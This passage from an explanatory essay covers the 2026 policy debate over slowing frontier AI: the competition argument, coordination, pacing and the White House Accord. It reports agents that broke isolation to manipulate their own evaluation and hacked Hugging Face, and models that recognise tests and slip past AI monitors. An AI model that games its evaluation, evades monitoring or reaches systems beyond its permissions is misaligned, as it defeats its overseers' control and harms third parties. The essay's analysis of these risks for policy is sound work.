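# Competition or Coordination: How to Answer Warnings of Catastrophic Risk from AI

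## The warnings and the two kinds of reply

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale. Warnings of it have multiplied since 2023 and now come from governments and the heads of the companies building AI as well as from researchers. Two replies dominate the political debate. One, the competition argument, is that slowing down is futile or harmful because rivals will carry on. The other, a coordination proposal, is a plan for several developers or states to accept the same limits so that none loses out by being careful.

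Both replies appeared within days of each other in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay asking the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. President Donald Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that the United States was "leading China on AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, which collected these statements, also includes answers from people who work in computer security. One of them, John Strand, said that slowing down only works if each side believes "the other guy is going to slow down too".

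Both sides accept Strand's condition. People who make the competition argument treat it as a reason to keep going, because they doubt the other side will ever slow, while those who propose coordination treat it as something an agreement has to supply. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, put the competition argument plainly the same week, saying there could be no moratorium without losing the edge to China, a remark that Qi (2026) relayed from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave the other reply on 30 November, saying that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans always keep control of AI systems, as ITPro reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

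### What the warnings are about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. One such system can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs a single task, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. So a model that can write accounting software can also look for security flaws in it. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI #197*, the latest frontier model at the start of December 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Training and running these systems takes computing power, or compute, which is counted in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Each step up in capability multiplies the compute required, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes, which is one reason only a handful of companies work at the frontier.

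The most serious warnings concern loss of control. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Developers train a frontier model on examples and rewards rather than specifying its aims directly, and training can produce a model that scores well in ways they did not intend. A chatbot with the wrong aim may give a bad answer, but an AI agent, which carries out long tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line, can do real damage. A system far more capable than its overseers might do damage that they could not notice or undo.

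Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the strongest version of this view. Their 2025 book argued that superhuman AI, if anyone builds it with methods like today's, will kill everyone. A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) traced a series of incidents from May, when agents began to break loose inside OpenAI, to July, when agents broke into other companies. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, is much less sure of disaster but still put the risk of a species-ending catastrophe within ten years above 10 percent, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. These are judgements, since there is no record of past cases from which to calculate the odds, and well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

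Misuse is a separate danger because it doesn't require a failure of alignment. A model that does exactly what its user asks can help an attacker. Serious cyberattacks used to depend on a small number of highly skilled criminals. In *AI cyber threats*, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in April that new models were becoming able to do work that had required this expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. The worry about biological weapons is similarly that a model could replace the trained specialist a would-be attacker lacks.

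There are at least some measurements for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete unaided. According to ITPro, that length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five. Burnham also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which had to take some services offline. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that the authorities had not yet established who was behind the attack.

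Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement, would make both dangers harder to manage. Companies are already moving toward it by handing more and more of their own research to AI agents, and the better AI that results can do still more of the research. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, says that dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has measured them or tested safeguards against them, and that each generation of models would have more influence over the next. It adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

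### From the pause letter to the Institute's letter

The present debate dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter proposed a coordinated pause, under which all key actors would take part, outsiders would be able to verify it, and governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The leading companies did not pause. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July.

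In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. The statement contained no specific proposals, which presumably made it easier for the heads of rival companies to sign.

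For three years the loss-of-control warnings rested mostly on theory and laboratory tests. Then, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated over five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. It judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

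How much this proves is debatable. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, so it is no surprise that they tried to hack, and METR's finding does not suggest that they wanted to harm anyone. But their behaviour was close to the failure that alignment researchers had described, in which a system uses an unauthorised route to raise its score. Such behaviour can no longer be called hypothetical. Both the isolation and the monitoring failed.

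Four months later, AISI's directors made the wider case to the British government in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. They thought that AI could outgrow people's capacity to supervise and restrain it if nothing changes, though they called themselves "highly uncertain". They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

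Part of their evidence concerns the automation of research. In August Claude models did most of the work in 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, against less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI the average researcher directed almost six eight-hour days of agent work per day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported these figures together with the caveats that the directors attached to them. Shortages of compute or of new training data could slow things down, and so could the models' weakness at interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the data also comes from the developers' own assessments. (Anthropic itself noted in September that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent.)

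Progress does not speed up in proportion to the amount of work agents do. OpenAI's figure for agent work grew roughly twelvefold in a year, while METR's estimate, which ai-monitor repeats from the letter, is that models are improving about twice as fast as before. A doubling still matters a great deal if oversight does not double too, and the letter's figures on oversight are worse. Anthropic's automated monitoring had flagged some 100,000 records of agent activity, and people looked at about 50 of them. In AISI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised 85 percent of the runs as tests, although the testers had tried to disguise them, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19 percent of known violations, and 51 percent once it could read the other model's written reasoning. All this suggests that the people in charge of these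 systems would have trouble seeing a catastrophe coming, though the figures do not show that one is coming.

### The reply that the risk is small

Some people answer the warnings by denying that the risk is large. Two days after Burnham's speech, the journalist Higgins (2026) wrote in *Hyster-AI* that fears of all-powerful models spiralling out of control "aren't based in actual reality", though he granted that recursive self-improvement is concerning on the face of it.

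Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had worked out a far more careful version in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. Before a new method affects the world, somebody has to build products with it, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. They expect this to take decades and to go slowest where mistakes can kill people. They also don't accept that a more intelligent system must end up in control. They argue that control depends on power over the world, which people can keep by using AI themselves, along with audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system may access. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative rather than impossible, and they prefer policies that make society resilient whoever turns out to be right. They think restricting who may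 build AI would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

They have since narrowed their disagreement with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Late in 2025 the two sides published a list of shared beliefs. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research would be bad, and that strong artificial general intelligence, if it came within the next decade, would not be a normal technology. The remaining dispute is largely about whether and when such systems will come.

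The events of 2026 provide evidence both for and against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The bottlenecks that AISI's directors list are much like the ones they would expect. But the July incident was a failure of the very controls they rely on, at a company with every reason to have them in place. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that it was also an ordinary break-in, that the victim discovered it, and that better security is the remedy.

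Their position also counts against the competition argument. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", but if AI spreads slowly and its benefits depend on how well a country uses it, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters much less than he suggests.

### What the competition argument leaves out

Coxon had said that people might die if progress continued at its current rate. Trump responded by talking about who is ahead. Even if true, his answer has no bearing on whether Coxon is right, and the same goes for most short versions of the argument. The argument can give a reason to run the risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk. Trump also said that "very negative forces" lay behind the growing opposition to AI, but that is a claim about the opponents' motives, and bad motives wouldn't show that they are wrong about AI.

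A speaker can complete the argument in two ways. He can say that rivals will build the same dangerous system anyway, so restraint would not make anyone safer, or that a rival's lead would be a worse danger than the one in the warning. He can make either claim while granting that the risk is real, or at least without denying it. How well each claim works depends on which risk is meant. It matters a lot who builds the system first if the danger is misuse or domination, but the builder's nationality matters far less if the danger is a system that nobody controls, except insofar as one builder would take more care than another.

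The argument is often made alongside a stronger one, the inevitability claim that somebody will build advanced AI no matter what actors decide, individually or together. That would rule out agreements as well as unilateral restraint. Johnson's remark does not depend on this claim, since a moratorium in the United States could give China the edge even if the two governments were able to stop together. Trump said on 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping, that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

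### Three things called competition

People use the word "competition" for at least three situations and switch between them. In one, companies compete for customers, money and staff. According to WSOC-TV, Anthropic said on 30 November that it was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, and its rivals were free to use those weeks to gain ground. A national law could remove that disadvantage, at least among companies in the same country, by binding all of them at once.

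States compete for military and economic power, and no national law binds a foreign government. Trump and Johnson have this competition in mind. Yet Johnson also said that AI companies can regulate themselves. That claim is about companies, and competition with China does not support it. His argument about China also gives no reason to oppose a rule that would not slow American developers relative to China, such as a duty to report incidents.

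Another race, between careful and careless developers, runs both across borders and within them. The reasoning is that if dangerous systems are coming, the people who worry most should build them first. But it is hard to know which developers are careful. Developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits, according to the AISI letter as reported by Inc. Russia. The July agents belonged to OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement. Anthropic, which asks the whole industry to slow down, withheld its latest model from AISI's testers, according to a Financial Times report cited by AJ Bell. Amodei conflates the two races when he writes in his essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Beijing called the appeals for a slowdown fearmongering.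 It would take evidence beyond nationality to show that a Chinese developer would be more careless than an American one.

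## The case for answering with competition

Most people who make the competition argument put it in a sentence or two and leave part of it out. In full it runs like this:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever leads in it decisive power over everyone else.
2. A rival will build it.
3. The rival's AI would be worse for the world than ours.
4. If we slow down, the rival won't.
5. So we should not slow down.

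"We" usually means the United States and the rival is usually China, though a company can make the same argument about another company. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A country that is two years ahead could lose a year and still come first, so the argument also requires the lead to be too short to give any of it up. Whether to race also depends on how the danger of racing compares with the danger of losing. If racing carried a high chance of killing everyone, a rival's victory would have to be extraordinarily bad to justify the race. Premise 1 also assumes that the winner controls what it has built, since a system that ignores its builders gives them no power.

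Plenty of sensible people hold beliefs that could fill these gaps: that the lead is a matter of months, that loss of control is unlikely, and that it would be a disaster if the Chinese government gained decisive power. But those beliefs need defending, which the short versions of the argument don't do.

### From Andreessen to Bessent

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made an early public case in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He accepted that AI would make cybercrime and other harmful acts easier, but thought people could also use it for defence, for example to verify that content is genuine. Fortune (2023) reported that he ended by setting the West against China, writing "We win, they lose." He wanted business, researchers and the state to work together so that America and its Western allies would reach "absolute global dominance" in AI.

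Vice President JD Vance took a similar message to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He told world leaders that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The Washington Times (2025) reported him as saying that it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories. Vance also gave grounds for premise 3. He said, according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, watch people and spread propaganda abroad. This is a reason to fear what such governments would do with better AI, but it has little bearing on whether they would be more likely than an American company to lose control of it.

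In July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan called *Winning the Race*. In the foreword, which Chiang reproduces on a personal website, Trump wrote that AI could reshape the global balance of power and that achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" was a national security imperative. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* summarised the plan's aims as speeding up innovation by companies, building infrastructure and extending American leadership in AI policy and security.

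That December, Trump applied the same reasoning to the American states. He signed an order to stop them from writing their own AI rules and told reporters that the race would have only one winner. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he said that Chinese companies get their approvals from the central government, while American companies might need approvals from fifty states.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, has made the case most forcefully. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said on 8 September 2026, adding that the large US defence budget would not protect the country, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes his version of premise 4: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Yeni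 Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he told a House committee it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". Premise 2 hardly needed stating, because Chinese companies already publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Straits Times described these models as nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the cost, although Washington has tried to keep its best technology out of China.

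Bessent made the most practical version of the argument in November, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to Al Bayan, he told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The argument is strong for cyberattacks, because a defender with a better model can find and repair flaws before an attacker reaches them, and may fall behind by pausing when the attacker doesn't. But it covers only misuse, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were American, with no foreign attacker directing them.

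Trump relies more on the size of the American lead than on the danger from China. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that his critics wanted to stop the country's progress because it was leading China "by a lot". In the same remarks, reported in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he compared fears about AI to climate change and the Russia investigation, both of which he calls hoaxes. Three days later he said the race would have a winner and a loser and no "second place", according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

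These statements are in tension. Someone who thinks the warnings are a hoax would have no reason to slow down even without China, so he doesn't need the competition argument. A larger lead also leaves more room to slow down without losing it, so Mike Johnson's claim that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium is easier to defend if the edge is thin. By late November Trump sounded slightly more guarded. He still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", but he also said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported.

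### Nobody can stop it, or nobody can stop it alone

The argument has a strong form and a weaker one. The strong form includes the claim that nobody can stop advanced AI, even by treaty. If that is true, the sensible course would be to build it first, or at least to prepare for it, for example by securing software and improving defences against engineered diseases.

The weaker form of the claim is only that no country can stop AI development alone. That supports refusing a pause that binds one side, but it leaves room for domestic safety rules that don't slow American companies down much. It also gives no reason to refuse an agreement, because if each side continues only because the other does, an agreement could let both stop.

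The administration's policies fit the weaker form better, even though Trump said on 29 September that "we can't stifle it". Bessent told the House committee that keeping advanced chips away from other countries was "very important". A government that believed nothing could slow China would have little reason to keep chips from it.

Yet the weaker form doesn't explain why Trump was reluctant to work with China. The reason he gave was that the United States was ahead, not that Beijing would refuse or cheat: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." On 29 September, a few days after the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, he asked why he would want to do anything with China at all. By this reasoning, he would reject joint limits even with a willing and honest partner. That can make sense if first place is worth a great deal and the danger is small, but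 the size of the danger is what the warnings are about.

Bessent's complaints about Chinese companies point to a problem with premise 4. He told the committee that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, was "a polite scientific word for steal". On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the units in which models process data, from American models since at least late 2024. If Bessent is right, part of China's progress depends on America's, and a slower United States would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. Partly for this reason, ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down and still keep more of its lead than many people expect.

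The obvious reply is to stop the distillation of American models and continue at full speed. That might well lengthen the American lead. Success would also strengthen premise 4, because a Chinese industry that no longer learned from American models would be less affected by an American slowdown. But it would weaken the claim that the lead is too short to allow a slowdown.

### What the administration offers instead of a slowdown

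Trump's first answer is that existing law is enough. He wrote on Truth Social that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that more guardrails could endanger the lead, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. After lunch with technology executives on 29 September, he named the Department of Justice and the FBI as the regulators. He has also said that the only safeguard the country needs is a strong and smart president.

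David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that liability gives AI companies a selfish reason to be careful, because a company whose product enables a truly damaging cyberattack faces massive claims. If a company's unreleased models are frightening, he wrote, it should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Liability does work for many dangerous products, but a catastrophe could do more damage than any company can pay for, and it might leave nobody to sue. Sacks was also telling a company to slow down by itself while its competitors carry on, which Bessent says a country cannot do. He would have to show that the pressure to keep up is much weaker among companies than among states.

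The main new measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, with particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and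 oversees the arrangement.

The Accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists attendees who did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who had earlier indicated support for Amodei's call to slow down. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. None of its four layers commits a company to delay a model or to stop training one.

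The external audit could still make a difference. The July failures happened at a company that already had isolation and monitoring, so another promise of internal controls adds little by itself. An auditor with proper access might find weaknesses that a company's own staff miss. Much depends on who chooses the auditor and how much it can see. Under the four layers, its findings go to a committee of the company's own board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law.

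The Accord is a small example of coordination, since six competitors made the same promises and none loses out by keeping them. It also suits the competition argument, because it requires no one to go slower than China. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. According to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, Trump approved of the self-policing, telling reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing."

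The administration has taken some steps itself rather than leave everything to the companies, and all of them are compatible with going as fast as possible. It has a framework for reviewing frontier models, but as of September had not published it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked the administration to do so, arguing that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own rules. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that Washington and Beijing would compete but also expected to exchange good practice on testing models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, he added that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, though no written statement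 from the meeting included this.

### Who gains from talk of a race

Companies that sell AI benefit from talk of a race with China. In early 2025 the administration invited companies to suggest ideas for its action plan. OpenAI, which was defending a lawsuit by the New York Times over its training data, wrote that without access to copyrighted material "America loses". Meta, which gave away its Llama models, wrote that open models were essential for beating China. International Business Times' *Trump's Call For AI Deregulation Gets Strong Backing From Big Tech* found that companies across the industry described China as an existential threat and asked to be freed from regulation in response. These arguments are suspicious because each company claimed that national survival required what it already wanted.

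Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*, reports Andreessen's observation that mentioning China changes discussions of AI policy in Washington. The China argument is also used in local politics. Trump warned in August that public opposition to data centres could give China the upper hand, and The Straits Times said Bessent's remarks of 8 September appeared to be aimed at people who object to data centres near their homes.

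*Whoever Wins AI* (2026), a column in Random Lengths News, goes further and argues that Trump uses hostility to China as a tool and drops it when it threatens the AI economy. It cites some estimates that AI accounts for about half of the S&P 500's growth in 2026. The column is a polemic, and it also claims that today's models are not intelligent in any meaningful sense. But trade policy lends some support to its charge against Trump. His administration has licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Supporters answer that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware.

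A more serious objection is that talk of a race can help start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, thought such talk dangerous even if no race followed, because it discourages the patient and open discussion that safety requires. If a race did follow, developers would cut corners, and one side could end up with too much power. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's leaders were racing the United States to superintelligence, and he feared that American policy that assumed they were might persuade them to start.

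If one government announces that it must dominate, another could feel threatened and speed up, which the first could then cite as proof that it was right. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, gave a similar account of China's motives at a conference in Malaysia. He said China would never let any country achieve dominance in AI, and "that is why China is so committed to push forward AI leadership". Gao isn't a government official, and he may have been giving a flattering reason for something China would do anyway. Still, he was objecting to the same dominance that Trump's foreword had promised.

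Talk of an AI race also makes it harder to propose a slowdown. When Amodei asked for one in September, Trump called the push a conspiracy that benefits China. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment. Amodei had invited some of this suspicion by telling democracies in his essay to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they could slow down.

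In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead is always better. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks weak evidence of Chinese advantages adds to American anxiety about the lead. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use for AI without advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although some famous researchers have returned to China. People also credit China with an advantage in data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and the country's large platforms block outsiders'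 crawlers.

If no lead is ever large enough, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to regulate, so people who say the country can't slow down yet should be able to say when it could. This seems the most damaging criticism of the argument as people use it in Washington, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

None of this shows that China is harmless. Nvidia would profit from selling chips whether or not a Chinese lead was dangerous, so its profits are not evidence either way. Either side can also question the other's motives. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect an established company from newer rivals. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would bankrupt them. These two criticisms seem hard to reconcile, because rules that protect a company would not be expected to bankrupt it. A speaker's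 interest in the outcome is a good reason to look for evidence from someone who doesn't share that interest.

Evidence for premise 2 is plentiful, because anyone can download Chinese models and test them. There is much less for premise 1, because whether a lead in AI would be decisive is still a matter of forecasts, many of them from people raising money to build it. The objection that rhetoric creates the race may be right about how the rivalry grew but of limited help now. Chinese companies have their own customers and investors, and they would be unlikely to stop because officials in Washington changed their rhetoric.

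## The case for slowing down while keeping a lead

Some people take a middle position between racing and stopping. They accept much of the competition argument, but point out that a country far enough ahead can slow down for a while and still come first. They conclude that the leader should use part of its lead to improve safety and work to protect the rest. This is usually called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development.

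Suppose, as a made-up example, that the leader is nine months ahead and both sides move at the same speed. If the leader drops to two-thirds of that speed for a year, it makes eight months of progress while its rival makes twelve, so the lead falls from nine months to five. If a chip shortage also limits the rival to ten months of progress, the lead falls only to seven. Without the shortage, a leader that stopped completely would lose its whole lead in nine months. Once the lead is gone, either the rivals have to slow down too or the leader has to speed up again.

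Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea in June 2024 with a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and thought this would be the worst possible time for a close race. If the United States had a comfortable lead over China, he argued, it could give up some of that lead if necessary to get alignment right. He mainly wanted the country to have the option of slowing down, so most of his advice was about gaining and keeping the lead, through much tighter security at the laboratories and eventually a government-run project.

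Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* applies similar reasoning to companies. Each company would work out how fast it could safely advance and commit to going no faster. The commitment would lapse if keeping it meant falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". That exception is sensible for a careful company with careless competitors, but in a close race every company might claim it.

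### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter to the US government, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, and Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

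The lab employees who signed the open letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. That made the letter easier to sign, since someone who thinks a slowdown would be a mistake today can still want one to be possible later. The chief executives also said that no single laboratory felt able to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which quoted Sam Altman on the "need" to slow down.

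### Why Amodei changed his mind

About six weeks later, one of the signatories asked for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) first explained that he had thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because he could not see what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he wrote, are full of information about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

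Two developments had persuaded him that it was time for pacing. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face. He argued that a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

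His account explains why safety researchers can use the time better now, but it's less convincing as a reason for having done nothing in 2023. Nobody needs a powerful model to train auditors, draft a law or work out how rivals could check on one another, and these are roughly the tools he and his fellow signatories found missing three years later.

### The three steps

Amodei's first step is to embed outside evaluators in every frontier company. They would come from an organisation such as METR and have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" that a company does what it claims. Bank regulators sometimes station supervisors inside banks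 in the same way.

The evaluators would see how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Models increasingly recognise tests, as AISI found with GPT-6.2 Astra, and an outsider who can read training records relies less on how a model behaves when it suspects it is being watched. The other steps also depend on this access, because a company is unlikely to slow down for long if it can't tell whether its competitors are doing the same.

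Anthropic committed at once to giving evaluators full access, and OpenAI promised to do the same. METR based its estimate of the recent speed-up on a similar review at Anthropic, in which METR researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff, as WSOC-TV reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, that neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

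In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to develop their products more slowly closely resembles one. Making the promise for safety reasons may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, even though the association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

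Shared testing methods are much easier to defend in court than a joint limit on speed. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The simplest way to avoid the antitrust problem is for Congress to impose the limit itself, since companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with each other. Passing a law takes time, though, and Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

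The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek what agreement they can with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The steps need not come in this order. In November he praised the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China, although American companies had not yet agreed on any limits of their own.

### Why he wants export controls as well

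Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and to stop Chinese companies from stealing models or distilling them without permission. These policies predate his call for pacing. He discussed export controls with ChinaTalk soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In the pacing plan, export controls have a further purpose: they slow the follower, so the leader can gain more time by slowing down while giving up the same amount of its lead.

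Chips suit this purpose because they matter even more as AI takes over research. A company with twice as many chips can run roughly twice as many AI researchers. Anthropic made this argument in a post describing two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its controls and keeps its advantage in compute. Democracies then set the rules for AI, and Anthropic thinks they are also most likely to engage China successfully on safety in this scenario. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes in its controls open and Chinese companies catch up.

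The controls may spoil the third step. Amodei published an essay in June that favoured an alliance of democracies behind export controls, and The Decoder described it as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Chinese state media also saw containment in his pacing plan. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the newspaper Global Times calling the plan an attempt to shut China out of governing the technology. Anthropic's prediction could still come true, since a government can resent a restriction and bargain to have it lifted. But Amodei's plan would keep the controls rather than trade them away, which leaves Beijing less to gain from a deal.

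### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the five principles in detail:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
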